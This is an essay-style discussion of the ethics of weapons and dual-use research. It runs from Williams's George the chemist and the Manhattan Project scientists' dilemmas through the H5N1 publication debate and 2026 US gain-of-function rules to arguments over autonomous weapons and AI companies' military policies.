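George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster. The older man wants George to have the job partly because the rival's zeal alarms him.

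A utilitarian will tell George to accept the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder how this could be right. He traced the advice to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which says that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. He argued that consequentialists have to accept this doctrine because they care about what the world contains and not about who put it there.

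Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps should accept, but he denied that this was obvious. If Jim refused, he would fail to prevent Pedro from shooting, but he wouldn't *make* Pedro shoot, since Pedro has intentions of his own.

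Williams used "integrity" to mean living by one's own convictions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but a utilitarian tells him to set it aside and spend his working life developing weapons he hates, because the rival is keen on them. Williams thought anyone who accepted such advice would become alienated from his own actions.

Williams argued that a utilitarian can't really agree with George by counting the misery he would feel at work. If taking the job is right before we count George's guilt, then the guilt is a mistake by her own standards and should hardly decide the matter. She can't appeal to the example he would set either, because he is too obscure for many people to follow it.

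She may do better to tell George that he is being squeamish and protecting his own feelings while his rival develops deadlier weapons. Williams admitted this accusation is unsettling but said it adds no new fact. To accept it, George would have to treat his revulsion as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against other people's deaths. He sees his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, and he has no reason to think otherwise unless he is already a utilitarian, so the accusation begs the question.

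But the utilitarian can argue without appealing to George's feelings. The people whom the rival's weapons might kill stand to lose much more than George does, and he can't answer them by appealing to his integrity. People with very different convictions can also have integrity. A chemist who cared above all about defending her country might betray her convictions by turning the job down. Williams can explain why George shouldn't have to take the job, but not why, as Forge believes, it would be wrong for the rival to take it.

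Williams conceded that such examples may "beg as many questions as they illuminate", partly because they restrict the choices. The older chemist's prediction is less reliable than he makes it sound. George will slow the research only if he works less effectively than his rival, and then the laboratory may dismiss him and hire the rival after all. Even if George keeps the job, the rival may work just as zealously at another weapons laboratory. A careful consequentialist might therefore advise George to refuse, but if the prediction is correct, she has to advise him to accept.

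### When one person makes no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined George's problem more generally in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He observed that few people take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by the difference they make will find it hard to answer. He distinguished this excuse from others, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

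Glover answered that claim with a story about bandits. A hundred of them descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each deprives somebody of a meal. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no villager could notice what any one bandit took. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that none of the bandits had done any harm. Under his principle of divisibility, each has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers, which adds up to the loss of one lunch. An engineer who designs one small part of a missile likewise has a small but nonzero share in the harm it does.

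The principle applies when harm builds up by steps too small to notice, but not when nothing happens until a total reaches a threshold. In an election, for example, an extra vote for the losing candidate changes nothing. Some weapons projects also have a threshold, because the weapon either works or it doesn't. A consequentialist engineer should then ask how likely her own contribution is to make the difference.

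Neither answer helps with George's problem, because a rival is waiting to replace him. A bandit who stays at home doesn't save anyone's lunch if another man takes his place. Glover looked instead for indirect effects of refusing. He wrote that "acts of moral independence" weaken social pressure and teach people to treat the powerful with less reverence. This benefit depends on other people learning about the refusal. Williams complained that utilitarians tend to rely on such remote effects when they want to reach the respectable answer.

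According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, Glover also considered the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour if told that some wrongs make no difference. One solution the notes describe is to let only a few people know about the idea, as in government house utilitarianism.

### The race against Germany

Many scientists faced a version of George's choice in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that developed the atomic bomb with British help. They feared that Germany would build the bomb first. If it did, they reasoned, Hitler would surely use it, and an Allied bomb might be the only way to deter him.

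The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. In an essay quoted by The Independent, he recalled that he first tried to put the idea out of his mind, but feared that somebody else would put it into practice. He later joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, describes a dinner there in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

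Rotblat had accepted a terrible means for the sake of one end, and he gave it up when the end no longer required it. Bentham would have approved, and so could many deontologists. But Rotblat could not take back the work he had already done, which stayed with Groves, who had another purpose for it. Forge thinks no designer can avoid the danger of this happening.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, says that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. His departure didn't stop the bomb. It also couldn't do much to encourage moral independence at the time, because security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He had to pretend that worry about his wife in Poland was his only reason. The wider effects Glover hoped for came much later, after Rotblat had spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

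Rotblat remembered that colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought they could debate how to use the bomb after testing it. Others believed the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Richard Feynman, asked about it near the end of his life, said ruefully that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. A designer who plans to stop when the danger has passed may therefore be too busy to notice the change.

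### Trying to control the result

Some scientists who stayed tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee wrote that fear of Germany had been the main reason for starting the work. They saw nothing strange in building a weapon and then hesitating to use it, since a country can prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency. The United States, for example, already had large stocks of poison gas that it didn't use.

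The Franck Report of June 1945 proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. Its arguments were mostly about results. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would horrify other countries, make an agreement to control nuclear weapons much harder to reach and start an arms race. It estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

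Five days later, four of the project's leading scientists gave the government the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) said they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said that scientists had no special competence to solve political or military problems.

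Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, then organised a petition to the President. In a covering letter to colleagues in July, he wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", which he contrasted with expediency. He answered the objection that protest was useless by pointing out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest might have achieved nothing and could have cost them their lives. Scientists who risked only their superiors' displeasure, he argued, had a much weaker excuse. His argument implies that a protest should not be judged only by its chance of success.

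The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had seventy signatures, including Szilard's. The signers said that bombing Japan could not be justified unless the Allies first published detailed peace terms and Japan refused them, and that even then the President should weigh his moral responsibilities. They also argued from results, warning that the first country to use the bomb might open "an era of devastation".

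Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum quotes Teller's later recollection that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure. Oppenheimer was in a poor position to say this, because he had signed the advice to use the bomb.

That July, Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, recorded how 150 members of the Chicago laboratory voted on five ways of proceeding:

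| Proposal | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war soonest with fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
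| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 of the 150 voters wanted to rule out military use in the war. But 108 wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use, so the vote gives little support to dropping the bomb on a city without warning. The most popular proposal, "a military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean anything from bombing an empty field to bombing a naval base. Daniels got votes from about two-thirds of the staff he tried to poll, and he didn't ask whether they should have built the bomb at all.

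### Oppenheimer's defence

Oppenheimer discussed why people had worked on the atomic bomb in a speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, which the laboratory has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He said that some had feared an enemy bomb, though this motive weakened once the Allies were clearly going to win. Some had joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. Others had thought the world should know such weapons were possible so that it could deal with them, or that the United States was the country where developing them was least likely to end in disaster.

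But he said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". A scientist "cannot stop such a thing", because he believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it.

Rotblat had stopped, so stopping was possible. Oppenheimer's appeal to knowledge is weak too, because he had said earlier in the speech that he didn't feel any of the project's scientists had learned very much, in a deep sense, from it. The physics that made the bomb possible was already known, and they had spent the war turning it into a weapon. His argument is a better defence of the scientists who discovered nuclear fission than of those who designed the bomb.

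A more serious argument is that people needed to see the danger before they would control it. That argument depends on results, and in 1945 nobody could know whether seeing the bomb would bring nations together or start the arms race that Franck's committee feared. Oppenheimer later wrote, in an essay quoted in Time's *Expiation*, that the war had left scientists with "a legacy of concern". In his speech he had said that scientists must be "willing to take the consequences" of spreading knowledge, but most of the consequences of the work on the bomb fell on people who had never agreed to them.

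## Research that others may turn into weapons

The physicists who discovered nuclear fission were studying how atoms behave, and other people used the discovery to build a bomb. Biologists may now be in a similar position, because research meant to help doctors fight a disease can also help someone kill people by spreading one. The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, call this the dual-use dilemma, which arises when the same research could serve both good and bad purposes.

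*On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) collects essays that apply rival moral theories to the dual-use dilemma. One contributor, Seumas Miller, points out that almost any invention could help a criminal somehow. He therefore limits the term "dual use" to research that gives people a new way to do harm on a very large scale, which excludes inventions such as the baseball bat. He also excludes accidents, because in a dual-use case a second person deliberately misuses the work.

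### The dispute over bird flu

By the estimate Selgelid gives, the bird flu virus H5N1 kills 60 per cent of the people it infects. It did not spread from person to person, and a Dutch and an American team of scientists wanted to know whether it could start to do so naturally. They produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Supporters of publishing the work in full said publication would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus and help others develop vaccines. Opponents said a strain able to spread between people might kill millions, or even billions, if terrorists made it or it escaped from a laboratory.

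In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended publishing the findings without the detailed methods. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured eventually publishing the full papers. The board reversed its advice in March, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* printed the complete papers in June.

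The board seems to have changed its mind about the facts, not about a moral principle. Early public discussion had suggested that the Dutch strains were as deadly as ordinary H5N1, but the airborne strains turned out not to have killed the ferrets. The revised papers also gave more evidence of benefits to public health. Neither side begged the question, because both argued from outcomes that everyone thought important. They could have agreed about all the outcomes and still disagreed about whether a scientist who supplies the means for a massacre is more to blame than one who fails to prevent an epidemic.

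Doing the research and publishing it are also separate decisions. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, report that the debate has largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. An editor can make the work harder for a terrorist to copy by leaving out the methods, but the virus already exists and could still escape from the laboratory.

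### A small chance of catastrophe

Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, considers how far a scientist could settle such questions by calculating expected value. She would list the possible results of each option, estimate how good or bad and how likely each one is, and choose the option with the highest expected value. In one of Douglas's examples, a project has a 50 per cent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. On average it saves 2,500 people and kills 5,000, so she should not begin.

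Suppose instead that the work is finished and a journal has to decide what to print. Full publication has an even chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 20,000 people, so it saves 10,000 on average. But terrorists might use the paper to start an epidemic that kills 10 million. Leaving out the methods would halve the expected benefit and remove nine-tenths of the risk. The table shows expected lives saved minus expected deaths for two estimates of the chance that full publication leads to an attack.

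| Chance of an attack after full publication | Publish in full | Leave out the methods | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | −10,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 2,000, the journal should print everything, but if it is 1 in 500, full publication is the worst of the three choices and the journal should leave out the methods. An expert who calls an attack "very unlikely" could mean either figure, and nobody has enough experience of such attacks to say which is right.

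The last column also assumes that nobody else will make the same discovery. Douglas notes that in real cases there is usually some chance that somebody will, so the scientist has to compare two gambles. If a rival team is about to publish everything, holding back may prevent very little, as in the case of George the chemist.

Some results won't appear in the table. The psychologist Michael Smithson, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's volume, points out that researchers often don't know everything their work might lead to. For example, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated animals. They could hardly have assigned a probability beforehand to a result they hadn't thought of.

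Douglas accepts much of this. He allows that expected value may be only a rough guide, and that a committee of experts might do the estimating while scientists follow simpler rules. He also considers people who would refuse a gamble with a terrible possible result even if it were no worse on average, and people who think a harm counts for less when the scientist doesn't intend it. He suggests that expected value could still be the default, because everybody agrees that good and bad results matter. Anyone who wants to add such considerations would then have to argue for them.

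That comes close to begging the question. A deontologist agrees that results matter, but not that we should assume nothing else matters until somebody proves otherwise. She could just as well begin with a ban on helping people commit murder and ask Douglas to justify the exceptions.

### Harm through someone else's choice

The principle of double effect, under which harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means, might seem to excuse the flu researchers. They didn't intend an epidemic or need one to develop a vaccine. If terrorists caused an epidemic, it would be the terrorists' doing.

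The Australian philosopher Suzanne Uniacke thinks that dual-use cases are not typical cases of double effect. The pilot who bombs a munitions factory can be almost certain that his bombs will kill people who live nearby. A researcher's work will lead to deaths only if someone else chooses to misuse it, and she usually can't say how likely that is. But Uniacke sees no reason why the principle can't cover harm that depends on another person's choice. She gives the example of a bartender who is careful about whom he serves but foresees that a customer will eventually drive home drunk and may kill somebody.

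The researcher can be responsible for harm she doesn't intend. According to Uniacke, she has to answer for another person's wrongdoing if she can reasonably foresee it and her own act gives him the means or the opportunity. She then needs a good enough reason to go ahead. She must also try to prevent the misuse, and this duty is stronger than people's general duty to prevent harm.

Uniacke contrasts this with a man who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, even when its officers threaten to torture a hostage. He foresees the torture but does nothing to make it possible. Bernard Williams's traveller Jim would be in the same position if he refused to shoot a villager and Pedro then shot all twenty. A scientist who publishes instructions for making a weapon is more like someone who hands Pedro the gun.

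A consequentialist will ask why it matters who supplied the gun if the same people die. Uniacke assumes from the start that the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it can matter, so she doesn't try to persuade the consequentialist.

Even someone who shares the assumption will get little guidance from it here. Nearly all well-meaning scientists meet the conditions about intention, so those conditions can't tell them which research to do. They still have to ask whether the benefit is important enough to justify the risk, and whether they could get it more safely. To answer the first question for H5N1, they would need the same estimates as Douglas. The second gives them a reason to leave out the methods if health officials can manage without them. Uniacke ends by asking whether we need double effect to raise these issues. Her account relies mostly on researchers foreseeing the misuse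 and supplying the means, and neither depends on what they intend.

### What a scientist ought to foresee

Many scientists would prefer to leave these questions to somebody else. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally judging how people are likely to use it. A division of labour in which scientists make discoveries and governments control their use has some appeal. But it works only if governments can exercise that control, and no government can control what every reader does with a published paper.

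John Forge, who thinks nobody should design weapons, argues that looking ahead is part of a scientist's job. He compares her to a railway guard who signals a train to leave while a door is open. If a passenger falls out, the guard is to blame even if he didn't notice the door was open, because he, unlike a member of the public, was supposed to check it. Forge admits that nobody can foresee every use of a discovery. But scientists already describe the likely benefits of their work when they apply for grants, and he sees no reason they couldn't describe the dangers too.

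Forge applies the same rule here as he does to weapons, that only preventing harm can justify providing the means to do it. A scientist should therefore treat the harmful use of a dual-use project as if it were the main purpose, and ask whether the good use is reason enough to continue. Developing a vaccine might be reason enough, but satisfying curiosity could not be. If some risk of misuse remains, Forge would have the scientist share the results with a network of respected colleagues instead of publishing them in open journals.

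This test is a useful check on the curiosity that kept physicists at Los Alamos after Germany had given up its bomb, but it has drawbacks. People watch for new flu strains in many countries, and a private network may leave out the laboratory that first finds a dangerous one. A consequentialist will add that a death from a disease that open research would have prevented is as bad as a death from an attack. Forge puts the duty not to harm first because a person can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone, and so has to favour some people when helping. The consequentialist can answer that helping as many people as possible, counting every life equally, is still impartial.

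### When everyone is competing

Miller defends what he calls the "no means to harm" principle, that nobody should foreseeably give other people the means to do great harm if those people would use them. He allows exceptions, such as arming the police. This is close to Uniacke's view, but Miller also stresses that scientists work together and share responsibility for what they produce. If five men each stab a sixth, all five are fully responsible for his death, even if no single wound would have killed him. Scientists whose work someone else misuses usually bear less responsibility than the five men do, and may bear none if the misuse was improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices. But they can still be jointly to blame for failing to take precautions.

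Competition makes precautions difficult. A company may go ahead with a dangerous experiment because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do the same. University scientists compete for status and grants, and governments compete for wealth and military advantage. Miller adds that a state with a secret weapons programme can read what everyone else publishes and share nothing in return.

In one of Smithson's examples, two countries each hold a stock of smallpox. Each would like to be the only one with the virus and fears being the only one without it. Each therefore does better by keeping its stock whatever the other does, although both would rather that neither had the virus than that both did. A government that destroyed its stock out of conscience would not solve the problem, because the other would still have the same reasons to keep the virus.

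Miller therefore thinks scientists should decide carefully about their own projects and also support rules that bind their competitors, such as licences for dangerous techniques, compulsory training and security checks on staff. Consequentialists and deontologists can both accept this. He finds censorship a harder question, and thinks it far from obvious who should have the final say. He doesn't trust governments to regulate their own laboratories adequately, because governments are competing too.

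### What the rules should cover

Any such rule has to say which research it applies to. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, explains that the term "dual use" comes from export control. The European Union's 2021 regulation applies it to goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. The distinction between civil and military uses differs from the one between good and bad purposes, because an army can vaccinate its soldiers and a terrorist who doesn't belong to an army can make a bomb from fertiliser. Export controls are also badly suited to research, because a customs officer can stop a machine at the border but not what a scientist has learned by using it.

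Hähnel considers whether dual use depends on an item's properties, its user's intentions or the relationships between the people who develop and exchange it. He prefers the last view, though he thinks it must take account of the other two. He therefore asks what sort of risk is involved, who might misuse the item and who would suffer. These questions are more useful to a laboratory about to send a sample to a particular customer than to someone publishing a paper, who can't know who will read it.

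Hähnel also disagrees with Miller and Selgelid's suggestion that analysts should estimate how likely and how valuable each use of a piece of research is. He thinks this is impossible for some new technologies because nobody can measure their long-term effects, and he recommends double effect for evaluating them. But double effect requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, so he needs at least a rough estimate as well.

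### The American rules of 2026

In July 2026 the American government announced its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The director of the National Institutes of Health called it the first explicit federal ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*). Such research gives a pathogen new properties, for example by making it deadlier or easier to spread.

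*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the policy bars seven kinds of research from federal funding, including work that may help a pathogen spread or escape the immune system. It also bars the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, which American scientists had reconstructed in a study published in 2005. The H5N1 studies would probably not qualify for federal money today. Before applying for a grant, researchers must identify any work that could seriously harm people or agriculture and assess its risks and benefits. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, then reviews any project that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

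A consequentialist could support a flat ban, even though it looks like a deontologist's constraint. Scientists whose careers depend on a project are poorly placed to judge whether its risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000, and they may do less harm if they can't decide whether to go ahead. The independent board is also a sensible answer to this problem.

The harm from a ban is harder to see, because nobody can count the patients whom abandoned research would have saved. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes experts who warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and 虎嗅网 reports that they will stay suspended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long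 wanted stricter rules but thinks these could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which could settle some of these doubts. But the policy covers only federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a new law to extend it to privately funded work. Until then, a company can pay for an experiment that a university may not do with a federal grant.

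## Military AI

Like a flu experiment, an AI model can serve good and bad purposes, since the same model can summarise a hospital's records or help an air force choose its targets. Companies that sell such models, like biologists, have to decide what they will help other people do. Most of the moral argument has been about autonomous weapons, which the United States defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by a human operator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say armed drones have already done this in a few conflicts, but armies don't yet use autonomous weapons widely.

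### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for such weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected machines to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot out of fear for his own life. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has better evidence. It also won't take revenge for a dead comrade. Arkin cited an American army survey in which fewer than half of the troops in Iraq agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

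A deontologist can accept much of Arkin's argument. Her constraint forbids the unlawful killing of civilians, so if using the machine breaks no other constraint, she has no reason to prefer soldiers who kill more civilians. Arkin would beg the question only if he assumed that the number of unlawful deaths alone determines whether using the machine is right.

Many objections to his case also depend on results. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in a statement quoted by Galliott and Forge, warns that machines lack the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians on a changing battlefield. Engineers may prove that prediction about technology wrong. The campaign also warns that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of troops. Better engineering won't resolve that concern and may strengthen it, because a leader who expects few deaths on either side has less reason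 to hesitate.

Arkin's argument also concerns the rate of error, but the number of deaths depends on the number of attacks as well. Suppose an air force whose staff choose targets by hand makes 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong people in 2 per cent of them, which is 20 mistakes. New software cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent but lets the air force make 10,000 strikes, so the number of mistakes rises to 50. A consequentialist then has to ask whether the extra strikes achieve enough to justify the extra deaths.

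### Who answers for the machine?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has learned from experience, so its designers could not have predicted the attack. Its commander sent it into the area but didn't choose the target. The aircraft can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody is responsible for the massacre. He thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the people it kills, because we owe that respect even to our enemies. He therefore argued that armies may not use such weapons.

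Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on results. He could agree that machines would commit fewer massacres than soldiers and still object that nobody would be held responsible for the ones they did commit.

But someone would probably be responsible. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite, although he didn't choose whom the dog would attack. A commander who launches a weapon that he knows he can't predict takes a similar risk. Galliott and Forge agree that designers can be responsible too. Galliott adds that they can be responsible even when a weapon goes out of control, because they know such failures are possible. Sparrow can reply that taking a reckless risk is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, so no punishment would match the crime. That is true, but it is also true of many deaths that careless people cause without machines.

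### Whether a machine can have the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued that even if a machine made the same choices as the best human soldier, it could not make them for the right reasons. They compared it to a sociopath who joins the army because his family has always served. He obeys every rule and kills only people he is allowed to kill, but ending a life means nothing to him. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle if they could send somebody else.

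Someone can share that unease without any view about machines, so the argument doesn't beg the question. But Thomson and Scanlon, who think that intentions don't determine what a person may do, would say that the unease is about the man and not about whether his killings are permissible. An artillery shell has no reasons either, so we examine the gunner's. Purves and his colleagues could answer that the gunner chose the target, whereas nobody considers the particular person an autonomous weapon attacks. Yet gunners often fire at a map reference without considering any particular person.

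The three philosophers claim only that the machine's choices would be deficient in one respect, so other considerations could outweigh that deficiency. Suppose conscientious soldiers would kill fifty civilians by mistake and the machine would kill none. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the fifty on the grounds that enemy soldiers should be killed for the right reasons.

### A weapon that never makes a mistake

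Some of the arguments would still apply to a weapon that attacked only people whom the laws of war allow it to attack and never caused excessive harm to anyone else.

| Argument | Depends on results? | Applies to the perfect weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines would kill fewer civilians unlawfully | Yes | Yes |
| Machines can't tell soldiers from civilians | Yes | No |
| Governments would go to war more readily | Yes | Yes |
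| Nobody would answer for a machine's crimes | No | No, because it commits none |
| Machines can't act for the right reasons | No | Yes |

Even if Sparrow insists that somebody must answer for lawful deaths too, a commander who knows that his weapon will attack only lawful targets can answer for them as easily as a gunner can. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also says that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". This objection would apply even to the perfect weapon, but it gives someone who doubts that the line exists no reason to accept it.

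The laws of war let soldiers on both sides shoot at each other, so the perfect weapon would be as useful to an invader as to a defender. Supporters of military AI therefore often argue more about who will have the weapons than about how well they will work.

### "If we don't build it, a worse actor will"

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. In each box of this table, the first number shows how well the home country does, and the second how well its rival does.

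| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home country builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival refrains, the home country gets 4 points by building and 3 by refraining. If the rival builds, the home country gets 1 point by building and 0 by refraining. It does better by building in either case, and so does its rival. Both therefore build and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had refrained. The two countries with stocks of smallpox faced the same problem.

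This reasoning counts only the home country's interests. A consequentialist counts everyone's, so she adds the two numbers in each box. The total is 6 if neither country builds, 4 if one does and 2 if both do. Each country that builds lowers the total by 2, so she should tell the home country not to build even if its rival does.

To persuade her, the argument needs the premise that the rival is a *worse* actor, which would do more harm with the weapons than the home country would. It might, for example, use them to conquer its neighbours. The next table shows how good each result would be for everybody affected if that premise were true.

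| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country refrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **Home country builds** | 8 | 4 |

Now the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to build. If the chance is one in two, building is worth 6 points on average and refraining is worth 5. If it is one in four, building is worth 7 and refraining is worth 7.5. Building is better whenever the chance is greater than one in three.

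These figures assume that the rival will do the same thing whatever the home country does, but governments often build weapons because they see others building them. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of building if the home country refrains and a 90 per cent chance if it builds. Refraining is then worth 8 points on average, and building 4.4. The rival may also believe that it, not the home country, is the better actor. If each government draws up the second table with itself as the home country, both may build, each citing the other as its reason.

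Even when building a weapon has the best results, a constraint may forbid it. An interrogator can't excuse torture by saying that a crueller colleague would take over if he refused. A deontologist will say the same about building a weapon that is useful only for massacring civilians. But autonomous weapons can also fight soldiers, and the constraint against killing innocent people doesn't forbid building them for that purpose. To object to that, the deontologist would need a further constraint against letting machines decide whom to kill, and the best support for it is the disputed argument about right reasons. Even that constraint would allow machines that attack only other machines. Galliott fears that a general ban would rule out this defence. A threshold deontologist might give up the constraint if the rival's victory would be terrible enough.

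The argument is weaker when a company uses it, because if one firm refuses to build a weapon and another firm in the same country builds it instead, the country is no worse defended. The danger from a foreign rival is therefore a reason for *some* firm to build the weapon, but not for any particular firm to build it.

### Google's pledge

In 2018 Google published principles for its work on AI, with a list of applications it would not pursue. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the company was under pressure from its own staff. It had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens resigned.

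The list contained two different kinds of rule. Where a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This rule is compatible with consequentialism. Google also ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, with no provision for weighing their benefits. Like Forge, it based this ban on a product's purpose. It would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

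Google's ban on weapons looked like a constraint, but the company didn't say why it adopted the ban. A consequentialist company could adopt the same ban because it expected to judge individual contracts badly or didn't want to lose its engineers.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, as the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported. In Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the decision by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". They added that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people.

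This is the argument about a worse actor, but it lacks two steps. Google would have to show that democracies can't lead in AI without using it in weapons, and that they would lack those weapons if Google refused to help. The second claim is doubtful, because other American companies were already willing to do such work. Galliott and Forge mention Hassabis among the well-known technologists who had objected to autonomous weapons. He may have been consistent, since anyone whose objection depends on results may change his mind when he thinks a rival is catching up. But if Google had meant the ban as a constraint, stronger competition would not have been enough to justify dropping it.

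### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already supplying the Pentagon when the two disagreed over how Claude could be used. Anthropic's contracts ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from court records that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February.

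In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued from results. He said today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. He also said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help make them more reliable. These reasons would not count against a weapon that never made mistakes.

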